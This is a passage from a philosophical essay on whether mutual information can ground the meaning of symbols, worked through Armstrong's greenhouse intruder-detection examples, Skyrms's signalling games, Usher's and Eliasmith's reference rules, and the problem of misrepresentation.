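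This reply makes the alarm's status depend on which possibilities we decide to ignore. If we treat it as fixed that nobody climbs through the window and that the wind never opens the door, then a ring makes an intruder certain, and the alarm carries the information that there is one. If we count the wind as a real possibility, the alarm doesn't carry that information. On Dretske's view, we can't ignore the wind just because it is unlikely to open the door. He held that you don't know Jimmy has come home if the person you saw could have been his twin Johnny, even when Johnny hardly ever comes home at that hour. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, describes a possibility that is hard to ignore on any reasonable view, which is that children press doorbells and run away. Even if we treat the doorbell's wiring as fixed, a ring never makes it certain that there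 is a visitor.

Channel conditions, like Armstrong's set of environments E, specify the circumstances over which one assesses the correlation. But Dretske requires a perfect correlation within those circumstances, so he must either exclude the cases that cause even a small imperfection or accept that there is no information at all. Armstrong can leave the windy nights in E and accept a lower score.

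### Signals that change probabilities

In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) starts from a game that David Lewis described in 1969. One player sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The other sees only the signal and chooses an act, and the result affects both of them. Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how far it changes probabilities, rather than requiring certainty. A signal changes the probability of a state in this sense if the probability given the signal differs from the probability without it, even if the signal doesn't cause anything to change.

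Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, set out his account formally. The content of a signal M is a list with one entry for each state of the world, and the entry for the state Sᵢ is

log₂ [P(Sᵢ|M) / P(Sᵢ)].

An entry is positive if the signal makes the state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Suppose there are four equally likely states and the signal rules out all but the second. The probability of that state rises from 0.25 to 1, so its entry is log₂ 4, or 2. The other entries are minus infinity. Such a signal meets Dretske's condition, and its content can be put in a sentence, "the world is in state 2". Skyrms treats this as a special case. The quantity of information in a signal is the average of its entries, weighted by each state's probability after the signal arrives. This average is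 the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Earlier we moved the alarm from a greenhouse with an intruder on half of all nights to one with an intruder on one night in a hundred, without changing the alarm's error rates. Skyrms's quantities for a single ring are as follows.

| | Intruder on half of nights | Intruder on 1% of nights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an intruder before the ring | 50% | 1% |
| Probability of an intruder after the ring | 95% | 16% |
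| Entry for "intruder" | +0.93 | +4.0 |
| Entry for "no intruder" | −3.32 | −0.24 |
| Information in the ring | 0.71 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Average over rings and silences | 0.71 bits | 0.037 bits |

The last row is the mutual information. It is low in the second greenhouse mainly because the alarm is silent on 94% of nights there, and a silence hardly changes what anyone should believe. A ring is still informative, even though in the earlier calculation it left an observer less certain than before whether anyone was inside. Measuring the ring's information by the fall in uncertainty would therefore give a negative number. Skyrms's measure is never negative, because it depends on how far the probabilities move, whether or not they move closer to certainty.

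Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that the list contains the wrong numbers. A receiver who has to act needs to know how the world probably is, and once they know that, knowing how the probabilities have changed doesn't help. He suggests that the content could instead be the list of probabilities after the signal, which for a ring in the greenhouse with few intruders would be 16% and 84%. But a signal that changes nothing still has such a list. In their joint paper, Shea and colleagues adopt the new list and stipulate that a signal that leaves every probability unchanged has no informational content.

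Scarantino keeps both measures. In his account, a signal carries incremental information about a state when it changes the probability of that state relative to some background data, and its overall support for the state is the resulting probability. He argues that Dretske's definition combined the two by requiring the signal both to raise the probability and to raise it to 1. In the table, the ring carries far more incremental information about an intruder where intruders are rare (4.0 bits against 0.93), but it gives far less overall support to the claim that there is one (16% against 95%). "Predicts well" could refer to either measure. An owner deciding whether to call the police needs to know the overall support, while someone trying to find out whether the alarm is connected to intruders at all should look at the incremental information.

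These measures use only Shannon's mathematics, even though Shannon had set meaning aside. Isaac (2018) argues that information theory can account for content as well as measure quantities of information, contrary to the usual view. He finds a theory of content close to Skyrms's already latent in the standard theory, and traces it to Alan Turing's secret work at Bletchley Park. Lists of this kind are now routine in research on signalling games. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, uses "the standard information-theoretic machinery" to describe what signals in such games are about.

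### Five ways of guarding a greenhouse

All of these measures take the probabilities as given, which means somebody must already have chosen the circumstances. In his greenhouse example, Armstrong varies the circumstances and compares five agents, each with an internal variable that should match whether a human is inside the greenhouse.

The door alarm is the easiest to fool, as the window and wind examples showed. A heat-detecting camera, which responds to anything of roughly human size and temperature, works in many more situations, but a burglar can spray its lens with paint that blocks infrared, and a bear might set it off. A human guard who looks in from time to time is better still, because people are very good at noticing other people. Armstrong thinks it would be easier to make the guard believe in an intruder who isn't there than to get a real one past him. The fourth agent is a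 person with plenty of time and money whose only aim is to detect intrusions, and who can add alarms, cameras and crowds of onlookers. The last is a superintelligent robot with the same aim.

Each agent succeeds in a much larger set of environments than the one before, but Armstrong points out that these sets are not nested, so an agent can fail where an earlier one succeeds. If a burglar paints over the camera's lens and walks in through the door, the alarm detects the intrusion and the camera misses it. Someone disguised as a table might get past the guard but not the camera. A manipulation designed for the resourceful person's particular personality might not work on the guard. So we can't define "better grounded" as "succeeds wherever the other does, and in more places", because no agent on the list would then be better grounded than any other.

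Even the robot fails in some environments. Its conclusion is the output of a program, so in principle another program could run a copy of it to predict the conclusion, then send an intruder in or keep one out accordingly. If this second program made the robot wrong every night, the mutual information would still be perfect, as it was for the alarm that was wrong every night. But if it made the robot wrong every second night, in a greenhouse where intruders were present half the time, the robot's answers could carry no information. Armstrong uses the no-free-lunch theorems, as he did with temperature, to argue that no symbol in a computable agent can be perfectly grounded. He says this is even more obvious once one asks exactly what counts as a human, or as the greenhouse. He also says that in some "stupidly complicated" environments the other four agents all get the right answer and the robot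 does not.

To rank the agents anyway, Armstrong weights the environments. He starts with a complexity prior, which bases each environment's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. In the usual version, each extra binary digit halves the probability, so an environment that needs ten more digits gets about a thousandth of the weight. He then updates these probabilities on the world being roughly as we believe it to be. An environment that contains a working copy of the robot and a scheme for undermining it needs a very long program and gets almost no weight, while an open window adds very little to the program. Armstrong says he would bet that the total probability of the environments in which each agent succeeds rises in the order of his list.

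It is only a wager, and the numbers behind it would be very hard to calculate. The weights also depend on the programming language. Armstrong asks for a "sensible" one because a perverse language could have a one-word command for the environment that defeats the robot. The method also has to class each environment as one where the variable matches x or one where it doesn't. The door alarm in a windy greenhouse matches x on most nights but not all, so someone must decide how much correlation is enough before the method can measure how widely the correlation holds.

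### Bits and breadth

Grounding can therefore vary in strength, which is how much information a variable carries within a given set of environments, and in breadth, which is how large that set can get before the information is lost. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a greenhouse has no windows and a door that the wind can't move, and everyone who opens the door goes in. If intruders come on half of all nights, the door alarm carries the full 1 bit. The judgment of a guard who is wrong on 5% of nights carries only 0.71 bits.

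Both of them are now in an ordinary greenhouse, where half the intruders climb in through a window. The alarm rings for everyone who uses the door but misses those who use the window, and the wind sets it off on 5% of the nights when nobody is inside.

| | Intruder | No intruder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Alarm off | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.725 |

When the alarm rings, the probability of an intruder is 91%, and 0.44 bits of uncertainty remain. When it is silent, the probability is still 34%, and 0.93 bits remain. On average, 0.79 bits remain, so the alarm removes only about 0.21 of the original 1 bit. If the guard is equally good in both places, he still provides 0.71 bits. A ring from this alarm is nearly as good evidence of an intruder as a ring from the earlier one, which meant a probability of 95%, so most of the loss comes from the silences.

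A single figure for a mixed set of environments hides the difference between strength and breadth. Suppose three makes of alarm are each used in a large number of greenhouses, and each greenhouse has an intruder on half of all nights. The noisy make is wrong at random on 5% of nights in every greenhouse. The fragile make is never wrong in 90% of greenhouses, but goes on and off at random in the other 10%. The miswired make is never wrong in 95% of greenhouses, but is wrong every night in the other 5% because two wires are crossed. All three are wrong on 5% of nights overall, so each carries 0.71 bits if we pool the greenhouses. If we instead average the information from each greenhouse, the noisy make scores 0.71 bits, the fragile make 0.9 and the miswired make 1. If half the greenhouses were miswired, the pooled score would be zero, as with the thermostats in two buildings.

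The right figure depends on what the observer knows. Someone who knows which greenhouse an alarm is in can reverse the readings of a miswired alarm and ignore those of a broken one, but someone who doesn't know which greenhouse the signal came from can only use the pooled figure.

The same difficulty arises in nature. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, bacteria that follow the field north also swim downwards, towards water with less oxygen, which suits them. In the southern hemisphere, less oxygen lies to the south. Scarantino discusses a single bacterium, which he calls Little John, whose magnets point north. The probability that there is less oxygen in that direction depends on whether we calculate it from similar bacteria in the northern hemisphere or in the whole ocean. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who raised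 the problem, pointed out that nothing stops us from using a region shaped like a Star of David with Little John at the centre. She concluded that talk of correlation has no definite meaning until we choose a class of cases, and she proposed using the cases that the animal, or its species, has actually sampled.

Scarantino thinks that this is a good suggestion, but only as one instance of a more general rule that a signal correlates with a state only relative to some background data. These data may include sampled frequencies, laws of nature, or the fact that Suzy's violin recital ends at three. Once we have fixed the data, he holds, how much the signal changes the state's probability is an objective matter, just as a car has an objective speed relative to a given observer. Millikan's proposal has the advantage of specifying where the class should come from, but it works less well for the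 greenhouse alarm, which has no history of its own on the day the owner installs it.

Breadth also helps with correlations that hold by coincidence. Dretske denied that these carry any information. If A happens to dial B's number whenever C dials D's, he said, the ringing of D's phone still carries no information about what A is doing, because no law connects the calls. Scarantino disagrees. If you know that all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket today are silver, learning that a coin is in his pocket gives you information about what it is made of. But the coins in his pocket tomorrow may not be silver, and a copper coin won't turn to silver when he puts it in. In Armstrong's terms, the correlation is as strong as it could be, but the set of environments it covers is limited to one pocket on one day.

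### Is there a principled threshold?

Whether a symbol is grounded may not have a yes or no answer, though people often want one and Armstrong's "if and only if" seems to imply one. As the chain of lamps showed, if the threshold is set below perfection, every link can pass while the whole chain fails. Learning is another reason to doubt that grounding is all or nothing.

Skyrms describes two players who learn to signal by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each of two equally likely states, and draws a ball from the urn for the current state to choose one of two signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and draws a ball to choose an act. When the act suits the state, each player adds another ball of the colour they drew to the urn it came from. If every urn starts with equal numbers of both colours, the signals are independent of the states and carry no information.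 In this simplest version of the game, the players provably end up, with probability 1, with a perfect code, in which the signal carries 1 bit. *The flow of information in signaling games* also describes how signals that begin with no information acquire content through learning or evolution. Between these extremes, signals carry partial information. For example, when three-quarters of the balls in one of the sender's urns are red and three-quarters of those in the other are black, the signal carries 0.19 bits. No stage of learning is marked off from the rest, so if there is a line between ungrounded and grounded signals, it has to be drawn using something other than the learning process.

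A threshold could instead come from what is at stake for whoever uses the signal. Suppose that a burglary would be 50 times as bad for the owner as getting up to check the greenhouse, and that checking always prevents it. Getting up is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an intruder is above 2%. In the greenhouse with an intruder on 1% of nights, the owner would stay in bed if there were no alarm. With the alarm, they should get up when it rings, since the probability is then 16%, and stay in bed when it is silent, so the alarm is useful even though it carries only 0.037 bits. In the greenhouse where half the intruders use a window, the alarm carries 0.21 bits, more than five times as much, but it is useless to this owner. The probability of an intruder is 34% even when the alarm is silent, so they should get up every night.

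Dividing by H(x), the initial uncertainty, makes the ranking agree with the owner's, but only because of the stakes in this example. The alarm in the greenhouse with few intruders removes 46% of the uncertainty, and the alarm in the greenhouse with the window removes 21%. Suppose a burglary were only two and a half times as bad as getting up to check. Then it would be worth getting up only when the probability of an intruder was above 40%. The alarm in the greenhouse with few intruders could never raise the probability that far, so it would be useless. The other alarm would save its owner from getting up on silent nights.

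A second weakness of the share of uncertainty removed is that it depends on how finely we describe the world. Suppose an alarm detects without error whether an intruder is in the greenhouse, and one comes on half of all nights. If x is whether there is an intruder, the alarm removes 100% of the uncertainty. Now let x also include which of eight equally likely burglars it is. H(x) rises to 2.5 bits while the alarm still removes 1 bit, so its share falls to 40% even though neither the alarm nor the greenhouse has changed.

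Channel capacity, another quantity in Shannon's theory, does not depend on the base rate. It is the largest mutual information a channel can achieve over all probability distributions at the source. For an alarm that is wrong 5% of the time whether or not anyone is inside, the capacity is 0.71 bits, reached when intruders come on half of all nights. The capacity is the same in the greenhouse where they come on one night in a hundred, because the error rates are the same, so it comes closer than mutual information to describing the alarm itself. It still depends on the environment, since cutting a window into the wall changes the error rates.

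## Which feature of the world a symbol stands for

Armstrong's definition tests one proposed pairing at a time, and the same internal state can pass the test with several features of the world. The greenhouse alarm's state predicts whether an intruder is inside, whether the door has opened and whether the circuit is broken. If the alarm stands for the intruder rather than the door or the circuit, something besides passing the test must determine that.

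An obvious rule is that a state stands for the feature it carries the most information about. The psychologist Marius Usher proposed a version in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), and Eliasmith defended another in *Neurosemantics and Categories* (2005). No such rule can choose between two features that always occur together, because the state carries the same amount of information about both.

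### Features that always occur together

Suppose someone trains a neural network to sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but every cat is black and every dog is white. The network may have learned to distinguish the animals or only the colours. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* uses this example to argue that, within the training environment, the network's output is equally a symbol for "cat" and for "black". Armstrong thinks it is meaningless to ask which it really is, because the two words are synonyms in an environment with no white cats and no black things that aren't cats.

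If every cat in the test pictures is black and every dog is white, mutual information cannot show whether a network's output stands for the animal or its colour. When half the pictures show cats and the network never makes a mistake, its output carries 1 bit about the animal and 1 bit about the colour. Each feature is a relabelling of the other, so no calculation from their probabilities could separate them. Separating them requires showing the network a white cat or a black dog. In a balanced test, with equal numbers of black cats, white cats, black dogs and white dogs, the output of a network that sorted by colour alone would carry 1 bit about colour and none about the animal. But if only one picture in a thousand showed a white cat or a black dog, the same network's output would still carry 0.99 bits about the animal.

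Armstrong calls the features that go with a concept in a given set of environments its "web of connotations". Blackness belongs to the web of "cat" in the training pictures but not in the world at large, where the web includes having paws and giving birth to live young. The web can also change over time. If people one day produce most cats in artificial wombs, live birth will no longer be part of it.

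He treats the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument about translation in the same way. Quine imagined a speaker of an unknown language who says "gavagai" on seeing a rabbit. An English speaker would naturally translate this as "Lo, a rabbit", but it could also mean "Lo, food", "Let's go hunting", "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" or, if the speaker is superstitious, "There will be a storm tonight". Quine concluded that we can never be sure which translation is right.

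Armstrong considers the brain state that becomes active when the speaker says "gavagai". Enough observations will show whether this state predicts rabbits or storms better, so those two translations can be tested empirically. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" are harder to separate. If nothing in the speaker's typical environment distinguishes them, Armstrong counts them as synonyms, like "cat" and "black" in the training pictures. An experimenter might find a very unusual situation that separated them, but nobody could then say whether the speaker's response showed what the word had always meant or extended it to a new case.

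A larger set of environments separates cats from blackness, but it is hard to see how any set could separate rabbits from undetached rabbit-parts, since wherever there is one there is the other. Counting them would not help if every rabbit has the same number of parts, because each count then determines the other, and any internal state carries equal information about both. Armstrong suggests looking inside the speaker for other variables, one that corresponds to "part of an animal" and another to "undetached", and checking whether they become active along with the original one. This is a sensible way to find out how the speaker thinks about rabbits. But it does not use the connection between the original state and the world, as he acknowledges, so the extra evidence comes from outside his definition.

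A critic who thinks the two meanings differ would answer that words can describe the same thing without being synonyms. The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus, so a brain state that carries information about the position of one carries exactly as much about the position of the other, in every possible environment. Yet people had to discover that they were the same. On this view, mutual information can at best identify what a symbol refers to. It leaves out how the symbol presents that thing, which is part of what we ordinarily call meaning.

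The critic can make a stronger argument about the cats. After training, the network's connections already determine how it would classify a white cat, even if no one ever shows it one. So there is a fact about which feature it follows, and Armstrong's question has an answer even while all the pictures fit the pattern. He could accept this by including possible pictures as well as actual ones in the set of environments. His doubt about extending a word to a new case is also weaker here than for the speaker, because the network's concept can't change during the test if its connections stay fixed.

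Philosophers have had a similar argument about frogs, which snap at flies and at any other small dark thing that moves. Jerry Fodor argued that if nearly all such things in the frog's environment are flies, the history of the species cannot show whether its visual neurons respond to flies as flies or as dark moving dots. One has to ask how the neurons would respond to dots that were not flies. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, answers the objection that nobody could count all the situations that might have occurred. He says we only need to know which feature has the stronger connection, and that neuroscientists find this out by testing in a neutral setting, assuming that situations favouring one feature balance those favouring the other. The balanced test of cats and dogs is such a setting. It separates the features very well, but the experimenter chose its probabilities.

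### Near and distant causes

When one feature causes another, we can usually separate them, but the highest-information rule then tends to select the one closer to the symbol in the causal chain. In Armstrong's thermostat, the room's temperature affects the internal state through the current in a wire. Philosophers call the current a proximal cause of that state and the temperature a distal cause. The rule would tend to select the current, although people generally say that a thermostat registers the temperature.

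A theorem called the data-processing inequality shows why this is awkward. Let x be whether the room is warm, W whether the current is high, and X the state of the thermostat. If the room affects the thermostat only through the wire, so that someone who knows W can learn nothing more about X from x, then

I(X;x) ≤ I(X;W).

To prove it, write I(X;x|W) for the information that x adds about X once W is known. The total information that W and x carry about X is the same whichever of them we learn first:

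I(X;W) + I(X;x|W) = I(X;x) + I(X;W|x)

In a chain, I(X;x|W) is zero, so the information about the wire, I(X;W), equals the information about the room, I(X;x), plus a term that cannot be negative.

Suppose the room is warm half the time, the current fails to match the room's temperature 5% of the time, and the thermostat's state fails to match the current 5% of the time, with both errors occurring at random. The figures are then the same as for the greenhouse alarm and the lamp in its owner's house. The thermostat's state carries 0.714 bits about the wire and 0.547 about the room, so under the rule it stands for the wire. The difference of 0.167 bits is how much the wire would add to what someone who already knows whether the room is warm can tell about the thermostat's state. A better thermometer would shrink this difference, and a perfect one would reduce it to zero, but no thermometer could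 make the state carry more information about the room than about the wire.

This may not be a mistake for a thermostat, since Armstrong himself thought "measuring current" the better description in typical circumstances. The result is much harder to accept for perception. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián discuss a brain area that researchers usually take to represent faces. Activity there depends on earlier stages of vision and will normally be more closely related to those stages than to the faces themselves, so the rule would imply that the face area represents another part of the brain.

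In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober consider a chain in which a distant cause leads to a middle one, the middle one to a near one, and the near one to a belief. Each cause raises the probability of everything after it, and once a link is fixed, the earlier ones make no difference to what follows. They prove that no assignment of probabilities to this chain would make a rule based on mutual information choose the middle cause.

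A rule that picks whatever is most probable given the belief passes this test. In one of their examples, the belief makes the middle cause 68% probable, the distant cause 64% and the near cause 63%. But the rule has a different defect, because "a dog or a fox" is always at least as probable as "a dog". They examine eight basic rules that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them, and find none that handles both difficulties. They constructed another rule that handles both by comparing the squares of probabilities, but they describe it as "rather strange-looking" and show that it fails a slightly harder version of the test. They don't think this refutes the whole approach, and others have kept looking for rules. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes one intended to solve the problems of misrepresentation and of "a dog or a fox".

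### Several cues at once

A good reply to the argument from causal chains is that perception usually draws on several cues. Suppose the room has three thermometers, each wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The thermostat uses the reading that at least two of them give and makes no further errors. It is then wrong about the room only when two or more thermometers are wrong together, 0.7% of the time. It disagrees with any particular thermometer more often, 4.75% of the time, because it overrides a thermometer that is wrong on its own.

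| Feature | Information in the thermostat's state |
|---|---|
| The reading of any one thermometer | 0.72 bits |
| Whether the room is warm | 0.94 bits |
| All three readings together | 1 bit |

So the symbol carries more information about the distant cause than about any one of the near causes. The data-processing inequality still holds, because no single thermometer carries all of the room's influence. A blowfly neuron that responds to horizontal motion, one of Eliasmith's examples, is probably a natural case. A single light receptor in the fly's eye registers light from one direction, which reveals little about which way the scene is moving. The neuron's activity should therefore tell an experimenter more about the motion than about any one receptor.

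However, the three readings together form such a link, and the thermostat carries more information about them than about the room. Independent cues can never reverse that inequality. A defender of the rule must therefore explain why the joint state of the cues is not a candidate for what the symbol stands for.

Eliasmith tries to work out what a person's internal state stands for when they look at a dog in a field. The state does not depend much on any particular photons, which disappear when the eye absorbs them. It could stand for the set of all photons that ever bounce off the dog and are about to reach the eye, but the dog also makes noises, has a smell and feels furry, so the set would have to include sound waves, molecules and whatever passes between fur and skin. Eliasmith thinks it is far simpler to name the dog, which is the source of all of these. He adds that people also draw conclusions,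 such as that the dog is vicious, which make sense for dogs but not for photons.

The appeal to simplicity is convincing for dogs, where the list of cues is long and the cues have nothing in common except their connection to dogs. It is less convincing when a near cause is as simple as the distant one. "What most of the thermometers read" is a short description of a single feature, and the thermostat's state matches it perfectly. "Face-looking thing", which Artiga and Sebastián offer as a rival to "face", is also short.

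### Features made to order

Without a limit on how complex features of the world can be, any internal variable would match one perfectly. In 2019, Armstrong returned to the example of the guard who looks into the greenhouse. The guard's belief that there is an intruder does not exactly match the presence of intruders, because mannequins, gases that cause delusions and intruders disguised as tables can fool him. But one can define a feature that is present whenever there is an intruder he would notice or something that would fool him into seeing one. His belief matches this feature exactly.

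The matching feature need not have anything to do with intruders. Suppose the water in a nearby waterfall never moves in quite the same way twice. Armstrong makes one list of the waterfall's states when the guard believes there is an intruder, and another of its states when he doesn't. He then defines an external variable that is 1 when the waterfall is in a state on the first list and 0 when it is in a state on the second. The guard's belief predicts this variable perfectly. Armstrong calls this a variant of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's waterfall argument. With enough different states and no limit on how we define variables, we could "ground" any model in a waterfall.

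If this were allowed, Searle's complaint that information is in the eye of the interpreter would fully apply again. One could list the wheat prices on the nights when the alarm rang and invent a feature of those prices that matches the alarm, provided none of them also occurred on a night when it didn't ring.

The waterfall trick works only for past occasions. Suppose the lists cover 1,000 nights. On the next night the waterfall is in a new state that is on neither list, so the definition gives no value. If every possible state is assigned to one of the lists in advance, the new variable depends only on the waterfall's state. If the waterfall is independent of the guard, so is this variable, and the mutual information is zero. The trick therefore depends on treating the 1,000 past nights as the entire set of environments, and testing the match on new nights would expose it.

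The variable that includes everything that fools the guard would pass a test on new nights, because it would keep matching his belief. Armstrong's remedy covers both cases. He would penalise complex definitions, because when a definition is elaborate, the match comes from the definition itself. He also requires the external variable to use concepts that make sense without reference to the internal variable. We can still compare reasonable alternatives. For example, to find out whether someone thinks of black swans as swans, we can compare how well their internal state matches "there is a swan" and "there is a white swan".

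One way to make the penalty exact is to subtract the length of the definition, in bits, from the information gained over all the nights observed. If the guard believes there is an intruder on half of 1,000 nights, the waterfall variable gains 1,000 bits. But its definition needs about 1,000 bits just to record which list each night's state belongs to, and more to describe the states, so it has no net gain. The definition of "intruder" stays the same length however many nights are observed, so over a long enough period its net gain is much larger.

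This version of the penalty excludes the variable built around the guard's mistakes only until there are enough observations. If he is wrong on 5% of nights, that variable gains 0.286 bits a night by matching his errors too. If describing all the mannequins, gases and disguises takes 5,000 more bits, the gain will outweigh the extra length after about 17,500 nights, or 48 years, and much sooner if many identical guards are on duty. To keep "intruder" as the answer, the penalty would have to grow with the number of observations, and the definition doesn't specify how fast.

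The penalty also depends on the language of the definition, as Armstrong's weights for environments did. In a language with one short word for the states on the waterfall's first list, the contrived variable would be as simple as "intruder" is in English. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another provably changes the length of the shortest definitions by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can be as large as the length of the list itself, so the theorem gives little protection when the record is finite.

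Eliasmith suggests how to choose which language to use. He considers a population of neurons from which an observer could extract both an object's position and the square of its position. He first proposes that the population represents the variable from which one can calculate all the others. This selects position if positions can be negative, because squaring a position loses the difference between left and right. If all positions are positive, each variable determines the other, so he then chooses the variable whose units belong to a coherent and useful theory. "Position" is a standard category in the sciences and "position squared" is not, so by this criterion the neurons represent position.

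Scientific vocabulary has an advantage over words chosen case by case, because nobody designed it to fit a particular guard or neuron. But it also includes words for currents, photons and retinal cells, so it doesn't favour distant causes over near ones. A frog or an artificial network also may not divide up the world as human scientists do. Using scientific vocabulary makes the answer depend partly on which theories people have found useful.

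Armstrong thought his method was suitable for checking a correlation between two variables already defined by some other process. He warned that it fails if we try to maximise the correlation by changing the external variable to fit the internal one, or the reverse. If we say that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about, we are maximising in this way, so the result depends heavily on which candidates we consider.

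### Usher's and Eliasmith's rules

*A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* holds that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, which need not include the object that actually did. Artiga and Sebastián set out Usher's rule as two conditions. A state R represents a feature S if and only if

1. P(R|S) > P(R|S′) for every other feature S′, and
2. P(S|R) > P(S|R′) for every other internal state R′.

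The first condition compares features. Suppose dogs, wolves and fat cats can all activate a group of neurons, but dogs are the most likely to. Of the three, those neurons can represent only dogs. The second condition compares internal states. Another group of neurons might respond to all mammals, and most strongly to dogs. It still doesn't represent dogs if activity in the first group is better evidence that a dog is present.

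Usher derives these comparisons from what he calls mutual information, by which he means log₂ [P(R|S)/P(R)] for a single pair of values, not the average over all pairs. P(R) is the same for every feature we compare for one state, so the feature with the highest P(R|S) also has the highest log ratio. Roche and Sober test rules based on both quantities, and both rules imply that the symbol stands for the near cause.

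The two quantities can give different answers, as they do for the greenhouse with a window. Its door alarm misses the half of intruders who use the window, and the wind sets it off on 5% of the nights when there is no intruder.

| Feature | Probability of a ring when it is present | Information in the alarm's state about it |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder is inside | 50% | 0.21 bits |
| An intruder came in through the door | 100% | 0.69 bits |
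| The door has opened | 100% | 0.85 bits |

By the average measure, the alarm stands for the opening of the door, which fairly describes what it detects. Under Usher's first condition, "an intruder is inside" scores lower than the narrower "an intruder came in through the door". The narrower feature ties with "the door has opened", and since the condition requires one feature to score strictly highest, the alarm stands for neither. Narrow descriptions have a similar advantage with neurons. A dog standing nearby in good light is more likely to activate the dog neurons than a dog in general, so the condition favors the longer description unless something excludes it.

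Usher limits the candidates to possible causes of the state, and in his later comment he compares a kind of thing with the other kinds that the network can recognize. The rule works well on a list such as dogs, wolves and cats, whose members exclude one another and are equally distant from the brain. But whoever draws up that list has already decided that the neurons represent a kind of animal and not a pattern on the retina.

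When the list is fair, the rule allows what a representation stands for to change with its owner's habits. Usher describes experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures of cats and dogs and then learned to respond to a different feature of the same pictures, such as the length of the animals' legs. Some cells that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals. Usher holds that these cells now represent long-legged animals, whereas a theory based on the cells' history probably implies that they still represent cats.

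According to Eliasmith, a neural state refers to whichever causally connected thing has the highest statistical dependence with it under all stimulus conditions. He gives mutual information as a natural measure of this dependence. The causal requirement matters when, for example, two people look at the same cat and their brains respond in the same way. One person's neural state may then predict the other's better than it predicts the cat, but no energy passes between the two brains, so neither state can refer to the other.

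The requirement does not exclude states within a single brain, which do pass energy to one another. Eliasmith therefore adds that a computation connecting a state to its referent must not account for the dependence between them. When you reach for a pen, for example, part of your nervous system predicts the signals your arm is about to send back. Its activity depends most closely on those signals, but the brain's own computation connects the two, so the best remaining candidate is the position of the arm. The restriction still allows some thoughts about the brain. If you watched a live scan of your brain and thought about a neural state on the screen, your thought could refer to that state, because no internal computation would account for the match.

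Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computation as the processing of representations. We would then have to know which states are representations, and what they represent, before we could apply a rule that is meant to tell us. They also think the restriction excludes too much, since some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. In their view it also excludes too little, since photons and face-looking things are outside the brain and remain candidates. This last point seems the most damaging. Eliasmith could perhaps define computation without mentioning representation, but the restriction would still not exclude near causes in the outside world.

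Artiga and Sebastián find a similar dilemma in Robert Rupert's rule, which considers only natural kinds, the categories that are useful in science. If photons or types of neural activity count as natural kinds, these near causes remain candidates for what a symbol represents. If they don't, no thought that the rule covers could be about them, although people plainly think about photons. Artiga and Sebastián suggest also considering a state's function, which could be to represent something distant even when the state is more closely related to something near. But they point out that if the function determines what the state represents, it is no longer clear that information contributes anything.

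Usher's rule lets a state represent only one thing, which is a problem even without near causes. Some pairs of colours have different mixtures of wavelengths but produce the same response in the three kinds of cone in the human eye. A state in the visual cortex might be very slightly more likely to follow one of these colours than the other. Under the rule, it would then represent only the first, when the natural answer is that it represents either. His second condition similarly lets only one internal state represent a given thing. If one network follows a moving object by sight and another by sound, only the network that is better evidence of the object's path can represent it. Brains often duplicate information in this way, and there is evidence that infants learn better when sight and sound agree.

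Replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as" would help only when the probabilities are exactly equal. Rupert allows a representation to cover two kinds when they are about equally likely to cause it and far more likely to do so than anything else. As Artiga and Sebastián note, this rule can't distinguish a concept that really covers two things from a concept of one thing that its owner regularly confuses with another. Armstrong's definition avoids the problem of duplicates because it does not require a single best match. Both networks can be symbols for the object's path, just as a thermostat's state can be a symbol for both the temperature and the current in the wire.

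## Error and symbols for things that do not exist

Someone who regularly confuses cows with horses makes mistakes, and a theory on which their symbol means "horse" has to explain what makes these cases mistakes. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, which is a state's standing for something that is not the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), they often hold that a state can't represent anything unless it is capable of misrepresenting. This leads to a short argument against equating meaning with mutual information:

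1. A state that has a meaning can be false.
2. Mutual information is an average over all the pairs of internal and external states, and it doesn't assign any internal state a correct external one.
3. So mutual information alone cannot be meaning.

The first premise relies on a distinction between two senses of "mean", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates with measles. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she has it, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when it is false. Beliefs also keep their meaning when they are false. Information as Dretske defined it in 1981 cannot be false, because it requires certainty. Mutual information allows exceptions, but its formula gives no basis for counting an exception as an error.

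### An alarm that is always wrong

Suppose again that an intruder is in the greenhouse on half of all nights, and that the alarm's error rate is the same whether or not anyone is inside.

| Nights on which the alarm is in the wrong state | Information about intruders |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit |
| 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

As with the crossed wires earlier, an inverted alarm is wrong every night but carries as much information as a perfect one. To fill in the left-hand column, someone had to decide that ringing is the correct state for a night with an intruder, and the formula for mutual information doesn't include that decision.

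A defender of the informational approach could reply that the inverted alarm isn't wrong, because its ring means that nobody is there. On this view, a state means whatever it makes more probable. This rule uses the individual entries in Skyrms's list, not just their average, and it allows some errors. If the alarm is wrong on 5% of nights, a ring raises the probability of an intruder from 50% to 95%, so it means "intruder", and one ring in twenty is false. A state can even be false most of the time. In the greenhouse that has an intruder on one night in a hundred, a ring still means "intruder", although 84% of rings are false.

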